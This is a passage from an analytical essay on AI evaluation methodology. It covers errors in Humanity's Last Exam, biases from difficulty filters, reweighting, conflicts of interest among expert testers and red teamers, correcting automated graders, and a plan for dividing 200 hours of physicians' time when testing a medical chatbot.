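The organisers responded by reviewing the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They estimated a rate of 15.4% for the exam more generally. If one dissenting expert were enough to count against a question, which they consider close to FutureHouse's method, the 18% would rise to 25%. That difference in method would explain about 7 of the 11 percentage points between the two audits. The organisers also point out that experts often disagree in other demanding tests, and that physicians often disagree about complex health topics.

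An expert who disagrees with an official answer is sometimes wrong, so the disagreement rate is not exactly the error rate. But the exam's rules required every question to have one objectively correct answer, and a question that experts disagree about doesn't meet that requirement. If 18% of the official answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 82%.

The organisers had also been paying people to find errors. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results*, published a month after the exam was announced, offered a bounty for major errors, which only the first person to report each one could claim. This rewards careful reading but discourages repeat reports, since people who know that someone else has already claimed the bounty have no reason to write in. Repeat reports are useful because if ten people independently report the same error and nobody finds a new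 one, few obvious errors probably remain.

FutureHouse still found many errors after the bounty. Phan and colleagues have since introduced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam they can keep correcting. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions.

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts, AI models and their own reviewers. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation or formatting, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been faulty.

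Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops AI models and benefits if models score higher. Their method may also have raised the scores slightly. They treated strong disagreement between models and the official answer as a sign of a possible error, so they were more likely to catch an error that lowered the models' scores than one that the models shared.

### Why filters collect wrong answers

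A high error rate could arise even if no contributor was careless or dishonest. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, and none of the models gave that same wrong answer. All 3,500 of these questions would have counted as stumping the models and would have made up 27% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers.

Better models make this problem worse. If stronger models had correctly answered 95% of the sound questions, only 3,325 sound questions would have passed the filter along with the 3,500 faulty ones, so more than half of the questions that passed would have been faulty. The real numbers would differ, because some attempts were probably revisions of earlier questions and the reviewers removed many others.

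Humanity's Last Exam can't show how much harm the prizes did. The prizes, the filter and the short review could each have contributed to the errors, and there was no comparable exam without prizes. Comparing the error rates of prize-winning and other questions would not isolate the effect of the prizes either, because the organisers gave prizes to the questions they thought were best.

The people who wrote EuroExec's questions could not win a prize, but their questions also had to pass a difficulty filter, which keeps a test item only if some model does badly on it. Arnal and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answer each draft question, and a Gemini model graded the answers against the question writer's checklist. If the answers covered more than 60% of the checklist on average over five runs, the writer had to revise the question, the checklist or both. Passing the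 filter took about 30 attempts per question on average, or roughly 12,000 for the whole set.

An author could pass this filter by making the decision harder or by making the checklist harder to guess. In the grocery chain question, for example, requiring yearly costs might lower the model's score without making the choice of plan harder. Nobody has shown that authors deliberately made checklists harder to guess, but over 30 rounds of rewriting, even a conscientious author would have many chances to do so unintentionally.

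Repeated attempts can also let easy questions through by luck. If each minor rewording of an easy question had a 10% chance of scoring below the limit, a writer who tried 30 rewordings would have a 96% chance of getting at least one through.

The 60% limit is also the checklist coverage an answer needed to pass the final evaluation, so the filter kept only questions on which Haiku's typical answer would fail or barely pass. Fable 5 scored 56.9% on those questions, but the share of an executive's everyday questions it would solve could be very different.

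### Recovering the real failure rate

OpenAI selected for difficulty more mildly in HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from physicians' red teaming, and that the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5.

Suppose 10% of real conversations are hard, and each of these is 3.5 times as likely to enter the test as any other conversation. The share of hard conversations in the test would then be:

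(3.5 × 0.10) / (3.5 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 0.35 / 1.25 = 28%

If a model fails in 40% of hard conversations and 5% of the others, its real failure rate is 8.5%, but it will fail in 14.8% of the test conversations. An evaluator can recover the real rate by dividing both the number of hard conversations and the number of failures among them by 3.5 before calculating the overall rate. The table shows the calculation for a test of 1,000 conversations.

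| | Hard | Other | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the test | 280 | 720 | 1,000 | |
| Failures in the test | 112 | 36 | 148 | 14.8% |
| Conversations after reweighting | 80 | 720 | 800 | |
| Failures after reweighting | 32 | 36 | 68 | 8.5% |

Oversampling hard conversations gives a more precise estimate of their failure rate. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 100 hard ones, and the margin of error for their failure rate would be almost 10 percentage points. With 280 hard conversations, it is about 6 points.

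Reweighting works only if the evaluator knows which conversations count as hard, how much the test oversampled them, and that the selection within each group was random. Red-teaming examples do not meet the last condition. A physician may have spent an hour finding a message that made the model fail, and nobody knows how often clinicians would write something similar in practice. An evaluator could leave these examples out when estimating a failure rate and report the results on them separately.

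Weighting cannot correct for cases that the evaluator dropped altogether, because they have no results to weight. Suppose EuroExec's filter would have rejected 70% of the questions that executives really ask. Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the kind that remained, which would be 17% of all questions. Its real rate could be anywhere from 17%, if it solved none of the rejected questions, to 87%, if it solved them all. The rate is probably towards the upper end, since the rejected questions were easier for Haiku, but it cannot be calculated from the test results.

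Evaluators can drop entire tests for the same reason. *InclusionMed* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on eight medical benchmarks to choose benchmarks for an index. It left out any benchmark on which the top three models all scored at least 85 out of 100, or on which the eight models' scores were too similar. This removed three tests of medical knowledge and the original HealthBench. Dropping them makes sense for ranking models, but someone who saw only the remaining tests would underestimate what the models can do.

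Selection can also affect comparisons between subjects. Nie and colleagues kept HealthBench Professional and reported the scores of the ten models that did best in their index. The median score was 66.8 for conditions of the urinary system and 42.2 for conditions that affect the whole body or several systems. The second group may well be harder for models. But red-teaming physicians might also have pushed harder in some subjects than in others, in which case part of the gap would come from how the test was built.

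### Which model sets the filter

A difficulty filter can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Both get the same 40 right, each gets another 20 right that the other gets wrong, and both get the last 20 wrong. If the evaluator removes every question that A answered correctly, 40 remain. A would get none of them right and B would get half, although the two models had the same score on the full set.

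A newer model from A's developer may be at a disadvantage too, because it probably shares some of A's strengths and weaknesses. If it could answer 60 of the original questions, including 50 that A could also answer, it would get only 10 of the remaining 40 right.

On Humanity's Last Exam, o1 scored 8.0% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5%, but these scores are poor evidence about which model knew more. The organisers filtered the questions with o1 but not with DeepSeek-R1, which came out later, so questions that only o1 could answer were much less likely to remain. They also tested DeepSeek-R1 only on the questions without images, and the difference between the scores is well within the margin of error. The Nature paper describes the low scores as "partially by design". Models used to filter the questions scored above zero partly because they do not give the same answer every time.

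EuroExec's results may show this effect. Fable 5, which Anthropic developed, as it did Haiku, came first overall but second on the 100 questions where Haiku had covered at most 30% of the checklist. The difference could reflect weaknesses the two models share, but with so few questions it could also be chance. Arnal and colleagues chose a grader from a different developer to avoid favouritism. Filtering the questions with models from several developers would have spread any disadvantage among them.

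OpenAI built HealthBench Professional and ran its own models on it, which The Decoder considers an obvious weakness. OpenAI's control over the questions and rubrics could have favoured its models. But if the physicians did their red teaming mainly on those models, selecting for difficulty would tend to pick examples that they handled badly. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, a gap small enough for either bias to matter.

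GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, while physicians' written answers scored 43.7. Choosing conversations that models had failed on would usually favor the physicians, so it is unlikely to explain their lower score.

### Testers' conflicts of interest

OpenAI recruits outside experts partly because they are more independent than its own staff, which Ahmad and colleagues say reduces both real and perceived conflicts of interest. But outsiders have their own interests. Ahmad and colleagues treat the advantage red teamers gain from early access as a matter of fairness, though it could also affect the findings. A cardiologist developing an app might test the features she plans to use and neglect the rest. If she discovered an unexpected ability, she might keep it to herself until the app was ready.

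Ahmad and colleagues want tight control over information about new ways to get around a model's safeguards, because publishing them too early could help people misuse the model. This is a good reason for some confidentiality, but a tester whose terms forbid publishing a finding has less to gain from investigating it further. If the company then does nothing, outsiders may never learn that the problem exists.

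Some experts who grade AI work may be judging a possible competitor. An accountant who fears that AI will take over tax returns might mark an AI-written return more harshly than a colleague's. An accountant who sells advice on using AI might be more lenient, as might a contractor who hopes the developer will hire them again. Blind grading helps as long as the graders cannot guess which answers came from a model. To measure the bias, researchers could give two groups of accountants the same return, tell only one group that AI wrote it, and compare the marks.

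Finally, an expert may be reluctant to report a failure if doing so could expose gaps in her own knowledge. Suppose a senior cardiologist thinks a dose looks too high but isn't sure. If she reports it and the dose turns out to be correct, her colleagues may find out that she was wrong, whereas nobody will know she had doubts if she says nothing. This could be a greater problem for people with strong reputations, though that is also only a plausible guess. The physicians who graded German exam answers declined to judge more of the harder ones than of the easier ones, so experts may be willing to admit uncertainty if they have an easy and private way to do it.

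### Finding failures and counting them

Supporters of adversarial testing can fairly argue, against most of these objections, that a prize for stumping a model is the right incentive for finding failures and becomes a problem only when someone uses the results to estimate how common the failures are. If a physician spends three hours trying to make the chatbot omit the warfarin warning, one success shows the developer what to fix, even though her conversations were unusual.

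Developers can also reuse what red teamers find. OpenAI created an automated test for DALL-E 3, its image generator, by having GPT-4 write more prompts like the ones red teamers had used. Such a test can show whether a new safeguard works better than the old one. Its failure rate would be a poor guide to how often the safeguards fail for ordinary users, since few of them are trying to get around the safeguards.

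The reply is right about failure rates, but it omits two problems with discovery. A tester who earns the same prize for any failure will usually look for the easiest one to find, and may ignore a rarer fault that could kill someone. Larger prizes for more serious failures would help, but an expert would then have to judge how serious each failure was.

The second problem is false discoveries. Some questions in Humanity's Last Exam stumped the models because the official answer was wrong, and a five-minute check often missed the error. Having an expert spend an hour on each of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers would have taken more than three times the expert time that went into EuroExec.

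## Designs that make better use of scarce experts

Few evaluators could buy 13,000 hours of expert time. Most have a few hundred at best, and must decide how to divide them among looking for new failures, counting known ones and checking an automated grader. Published guidance has much more on how to describe the experts than on how to use their time.

### What published guidance asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how AI developers should report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. If people graded the answers, a developer earns half a point for reporting the graders' qualifications and any institutional affiliation, and a full point for also reporting how many graders there were and how it recruited them. Other criteria cover whether the grading was blind, how many people graded each answer, how closely they agreed, and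 whether an automated grader was compared with human ones. For a human baseline, the developer has to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how it recruited them, including anything that might bias the sample, such as drawing everyone from one research group.

A developer could meet the rule on graders by reporting that it recruited five people with microbiology doctorates through a professional network, whether they were recent graduates or heads of department. The rules on graders also don't require a developer to report how long the grading took or what it paid, although the imaginary graders in the example text are paid and spend an average of eight minutes on each question. McCaslin and colleagues assess only the reporting, so a poor evaluation can earn full marks if the developer describes it fully.

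*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), an older source, deals more directly with time and incentives. It examines six red-teaming exercises and provides a list of questions for anyone planning another, covering participants' incentives, time limits, the team's expertise in each subject and the blind spots its members may share. In the six exercises, some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not the cost of expert teams, who were the most expensive testers. However, the list doesn't cover how senior the experts are or say what a good answer to any question would be, so an organiser could answer every question honestly and still run an exercise with too few testers, too little time and no pay.

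Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, explain how to combine three evaluation methods in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*. Tests with fixed answers check basic medical knowledge cheaply, and automated graders score large numbers of free-text answers. Experts check the automated graders, judge complicated cases and do red teaming. The paper recommends that developers use all three methods while building a model, while turning it into a product and after release. It warns that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more, but doesn't advise on how senior the physicians should be, how long they need or how to pay them.

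McCaslin and colleagues and Feffer and colleagues both want to know who took part and how the organiser chose them. McCaslin and colleagues also value checking automated graders against experts, as do Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues. But none of the three sources explains how to divide a fixed number of expert hours, and neither STREAM's recruitment rules nor the 2024 list covers how many experts declined to take part.

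### Two careful studies

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra training had made a Google model better at a patient's first psychiatric interview. The researchers took unusual care over what their experts knew. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients. Each patient they played had one interview with the trained model and one with the original, at least 48 hours apart and in random order. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the 120 transcripts.

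The graders had practised for at least two years after certification and still saw patients at least ten hours a week. They came from a pool with a median of 10.5 years' experience. The researchers excluded anyone who had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous 24 months, because they might expect a particular result. This probably made the graders more neutral, but it also removed some of the people who know most about how these systems fail.

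The graders knew only that the study compared two AI systems. They didn't know which system had produced a transcript or that the transcripts came in pairs, and nobody graded both transcripts in a pair. Before grading, each of them scored five practice transcripts and joined a 90-minute video call to agree on what the scores meant. They earned standard consulting rates.

The trained model's interviews had a median of 60 turns and the original model's had eight, so a psychiatrist who played the same patient twice could still easily have guessed which model was which. Transcript length could also have influenced the graders, although the gain in the scores they gave was not clearly related to the difference in length.

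The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. Only one psychiatrist graded each transcript, though, so the study can't show how much the scores depended on the grader. Having a second psychiatrist grade 30 of the 120 transcripts would have added a quarter to the grading work and given at least a rough estimate.

An automated grader scored the same transcripts and reached the same overall conclusion, preferring the trained model in 55 pairs. But these included all 14 pairs where the psychiatrists did not prefer the trained model. A developer who relied on the grader would have learned that the training worked, but not where it had failed. When an AI model replaced the psychiatrists who played patients, the trained model's lead grew from 0.21 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its interviews shortened to a median of 16 turns.

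*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 researchers at choosing machine-learning experiments. The same AI coding agent carried out every experiment, whether a person or a model proposed it. Each attempt at any of the eight tasks was limited to 40 hours on a single processor.

Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short literature review. This makes the comparison fairer to people, since a model has already been trained on a great deal of published research. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for salaries, the preparation would cost about $480 to $1,900 per person. The experts then worked for a median of 67 hours. The average human attempt cost $9,123, compared with $282 for Claude Opus 5.5.

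Everyone prepared, so the study can't show how much the preparation helped, but it suggests that experts need practice with an unfamiliar system. An AI monitor rejected proposals that were too vague for the coding agent to carry out, along with a few others. The share it rejected was 69% lower in the last ten hours of processor time than in the first ten. Rejected proposals used no processor time, and Jaffe and Sherburn don't consider them clear evidence that the setup held the experts back. But a much shorter test would partly have measured how quickly people learned to write instructions for the coding agent.

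Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the human baseline, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. The baseline was the best human attempt at each task. This is a demanding standard, but it depends on how many people try. If one expert in five would make an outstanding attempt, a group of three has a 49% chance of including at least one such expert, and a group of ten has an 89% chance.

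### Correcting an automated grader

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest that automated checks could clear low-risk answers and send uncertain ones to clinicians. This would save clinicians time, but no clinician would read the answers that the checks wrongly cleared.

A random sample solves this problem, at least for estimating a failure rate. Experts judge the sample without seeing the automated grader's verdicts, and the evaluator adjusts the grader's overall rate by the difference:

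corrected rate = grader's rate on all answers + (experts' rate on the sample − grader's rate on the sample)

Suppose an automated grader flags 4% of a chatbot's 5,000 answers as failures. Physicians read a random 200 of the 5,000 and find failures in 14 (7%), while the grader flagged nine of the same 200 (4.5%). The grader's rate on this sample was 2.5 percentage points below the physicians', so adding 2.5 points to its overall 4% gives a corrected rate of 6.5%.

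The physicians' own 7% is also a fair estimate. But the grader flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of failures. The correction removes some of this chance error, provided the grader and the physicians tend to flag the same answers. The table shows how the margin of error varies with their agreement.

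| Both flagged | Only the physicians flagged | Only the grader flagged | Corrected rate | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 6.5% | ±2.2 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 | 6.5% | ±3.2 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 6.5% | ±4.0 |

The physicians' ratings alone give a rate of 7%, with a margin of ±3.5 points. If the physicians and the grader agree on fewer than about five of the flagged answers, using the grader to correct this estimate makes it worse. Even in the best case, the real rate could be between about 4% and 9%, and these margins are rough because they depend on a few disagreements. At ten minutes an answer, the sample takes 33 hours of physicians' time. Halving the margin would take 800 answers and 133 hours.

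In the first row of the table, the physicians found five failures among the answers the grader had cleared. At that rate, the full set would contain about 125 more. A clinician who read only the answers the grader had flagged would see none of them.

Automated graders often favour answers from the model they are built on, so a correction to a grader's scores for one model may not work for another. An evaluator who compares two models should therefore have experts grade a sample of answers from each.

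The correction also brings the grader only to the physicians' standard, so the physicians' own errors remain. If they recognise 70% of failures and never object to a sound answer, a corrected rate of 6.5% means a real failure rate of about 9.3%. If they also object to 1% of sound answers, the real rate is about 8%. The evaluator can use planted errors to roughly estimate how often physicians recognise failures and how often they object to sound answers.

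### Estimating what nobody found

A failure rate covers only the failures that somebody recognised. To estimate how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered, an evaluator can check how much the findings of two panels that worked separately overlap. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many reappear in a second catch.

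Suppose one panel finds 20 kinds of failure, the other finds 15, and six are on both lists. Together they know of 29 kinds. The second panel found six of the first panel's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the kinds there are, its 15 imply a total of 50:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

About 21 kinds would then remain undiscovered. But the estimated total depends heavily on a small overlap, and a standard calculation puts its 95% range at roughly 35 to 80. It also depends on the evaluator's judgment about when two descriptions refer to the same failure. One more match would lower the estimate to 43, and one fewer would raise it to 60.

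Similar panels make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 kinds of failure, and 50 of them appear only when a user leaves out something that physicians always mention. Two panels of physicians could find 20 and 15 of the other 50, with six in common. The estimate would again be 50, and the results would give no sign of the 50 that neither panel could find. If both panels also began with the same well-known drug interactions, they might share 12 findings instead of six. The estimate would then drop to 25, only two more than the 23 kinds they had found.

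Some failures are also easier for everyone to find, which increases the overlap even between quite different panels and lowers the estimate, so it is usually safer to treat it as a minimum. The estimate can also be too high if the evaluator gives the panels different topics. If one panel tested heart drugs and the other tested antibiotics, they might share only one finding, and the formula would give 300. Both panels should cover the same topics, and each should include a variety of people.

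### Dividing 200 hours

Suppose the developer of a chatbot that answers questions about medicines can hire 20 physicians for ten hours each. This would cost $30,000 at the $150 an hour that Mercor advertised for scoring medical answers. The developer also recruits several hundred lay users, who cost far less. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the physicians' time.

| Work | Hours | What the physicians do | Support for including it |
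|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 20 | Attend a briefing and judge four test answers each | Some evidence |
| Open-ended probing | 60 | Look for failures in two separate panels of ten | Good evidence for varied testers; judgement for two panels |
| Random review | 40 | Judge 240 random answers | Statistical theory |
| Repeated grading | 20 | Give second opinions on 120 of those answers | Good evidence that physicians disagree |
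| Long sessions | 40 | Read 60 long conversations and 20 two-week histories | Good evidence |
| Claimed identities | 20 | Write 40 questions and check 60 answers | Mixed evidence |

The number of hours in each row is a judgement, since nobody seems to have tested different ways of dividing the same budget.

**Preparation.** Each physician spends 20 minutes learning about common AI faults and 40 minutes judging four answers, two of which contain a planted error. The briefing is worthwhile because experts may not know what to check, like the scientists in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues who overlooked invented citations. Together, the 20 physicians have 40 chances to catch a planted error. If they caught 28, their recognition rate would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The briefing should probably come after the first hour of probing, because it might otherwise steer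 both panels towards the same known faults and make their lists overlap too much.

**Open-ended probing.** Each physician spends two hours trying to make the chatbot fail and one hour reading conversations that lay users on the same panel have just held. The Oxford trial is good evidence for including lay users, who leave out facts that a physician would mention. The developer gives both panels the same ten topics and asks testers to move on after two similar findings, so that they don't keep repeating the easiest failures to find. The developer pays testers by the hour, although no experiment shows that this produces better reports than a prize would. A single team of 20 who shared their findings would waste less time on duplicates, but the developer would have no second list for estimating what the team missed.

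**Random review.** The physicians judge one random answer from each of 240 lay users, so that the answers are independent. An automated grader scores every answer, and the developer uses the physicians' judgments to correct the grader's failure rate. With disagreements like those in the first two rows of the earlier table, the margin of error would be between 2 and 3 points. Using all 200 hours this way would cover 1,200 answers and reduce the margin to about 1 point. That might be reasonable for a hospital that only wants to know how often ordinary answers go wrong. But the developer also needs to know what to fix, and a random sample contains few rare failures.

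In **repeated grading**, a second physician judges the same answers without knowing the first physician's judgments. If the developer chose 120 answers at random, only about eight would contain a failure, too few to show how often physicians agree about failures. A better sample would include every answer that the first physician or the automated grader flagged, probably about 20, and 100 chosen at random from the rest. The developer would then have to weight the results, because flagged answers are overrepresented. Spending the same 20 hours on 120 new answers would narrow the margin of error on the failure rate to between 1.6 and 2.4 points. But a precise rate is of limited use if another physician would have produced a very different one, as happened with the two clinicians in Afrasyab's study of incomplete questions.

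**Long sessions.** Sixty lay users each hold one long conversation with the chatbot, and a physician spends 20 minutes reading each conversation. Another 20 lay users use the chatbot for two weeks, and a physician spends an hour on each person's history. There is good evidence for testing beyond the first reply, because most of GPT-5.5's rule-breaking in the simulated counselling conversations came after it. The two-week period is a guess and is half the length of the study by Kirk and colleagues.

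The 60 conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that occurs in 5% of long conversations, but only a 45% chance for one that occurs in 1%. AI models playing patients could supply thousands more conversations for the automated grader, which would help it find rare failures. They shouldn't replace the lay users, because the gains that Schmidgall and colleagues measured with simulated patients hardly matched the psychiatrists' results when compared scenario by scenario.

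**Claimed identities.** The physicians spend ten hours writing 40 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible mistake. The developer asks the chatbot each question in four versions. One version states no opinion. The other three present the mistake as the belief of a patient using the chatbot, a physician using it, or a cardiologist the user mentions. Nothing else in the message changes. The automated grader scores the 160 answers, and the physicians spend the other ten hours checking 60 of them.

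Because the patient and the physician ask identical questions, even 40 questions can reveal a fairly large effect. Suppose the chatbot corrects the patient but agrees with the physician on six questions, and never does the reverse. If identity made no difference, a split that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. Smaller effects could easily go unnoticed. The evidence for this test is mixed because some models defer strongly to claimed experts and others barely do, but a developer can't tell which kind it has without running the test.

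### Where to use the most senior people

The evidence on seniority gives the developer little reason to fill all 20 places with eminent specialists. It could recruit practising physicians from different specialties and countries, and use the planted errors to see who notices the most. If two or three eminent specialists can spare a few hours, they could settle the cases on which the other physicians disagreed, as Forum AI's senior experts do. Their decisions would also be judgements, since a distinguished specialist may be no more accurate than the physicians who disagreed. The developer could check the specialists' accuracy by mixing a few answers with planted errors among the disputed ones.
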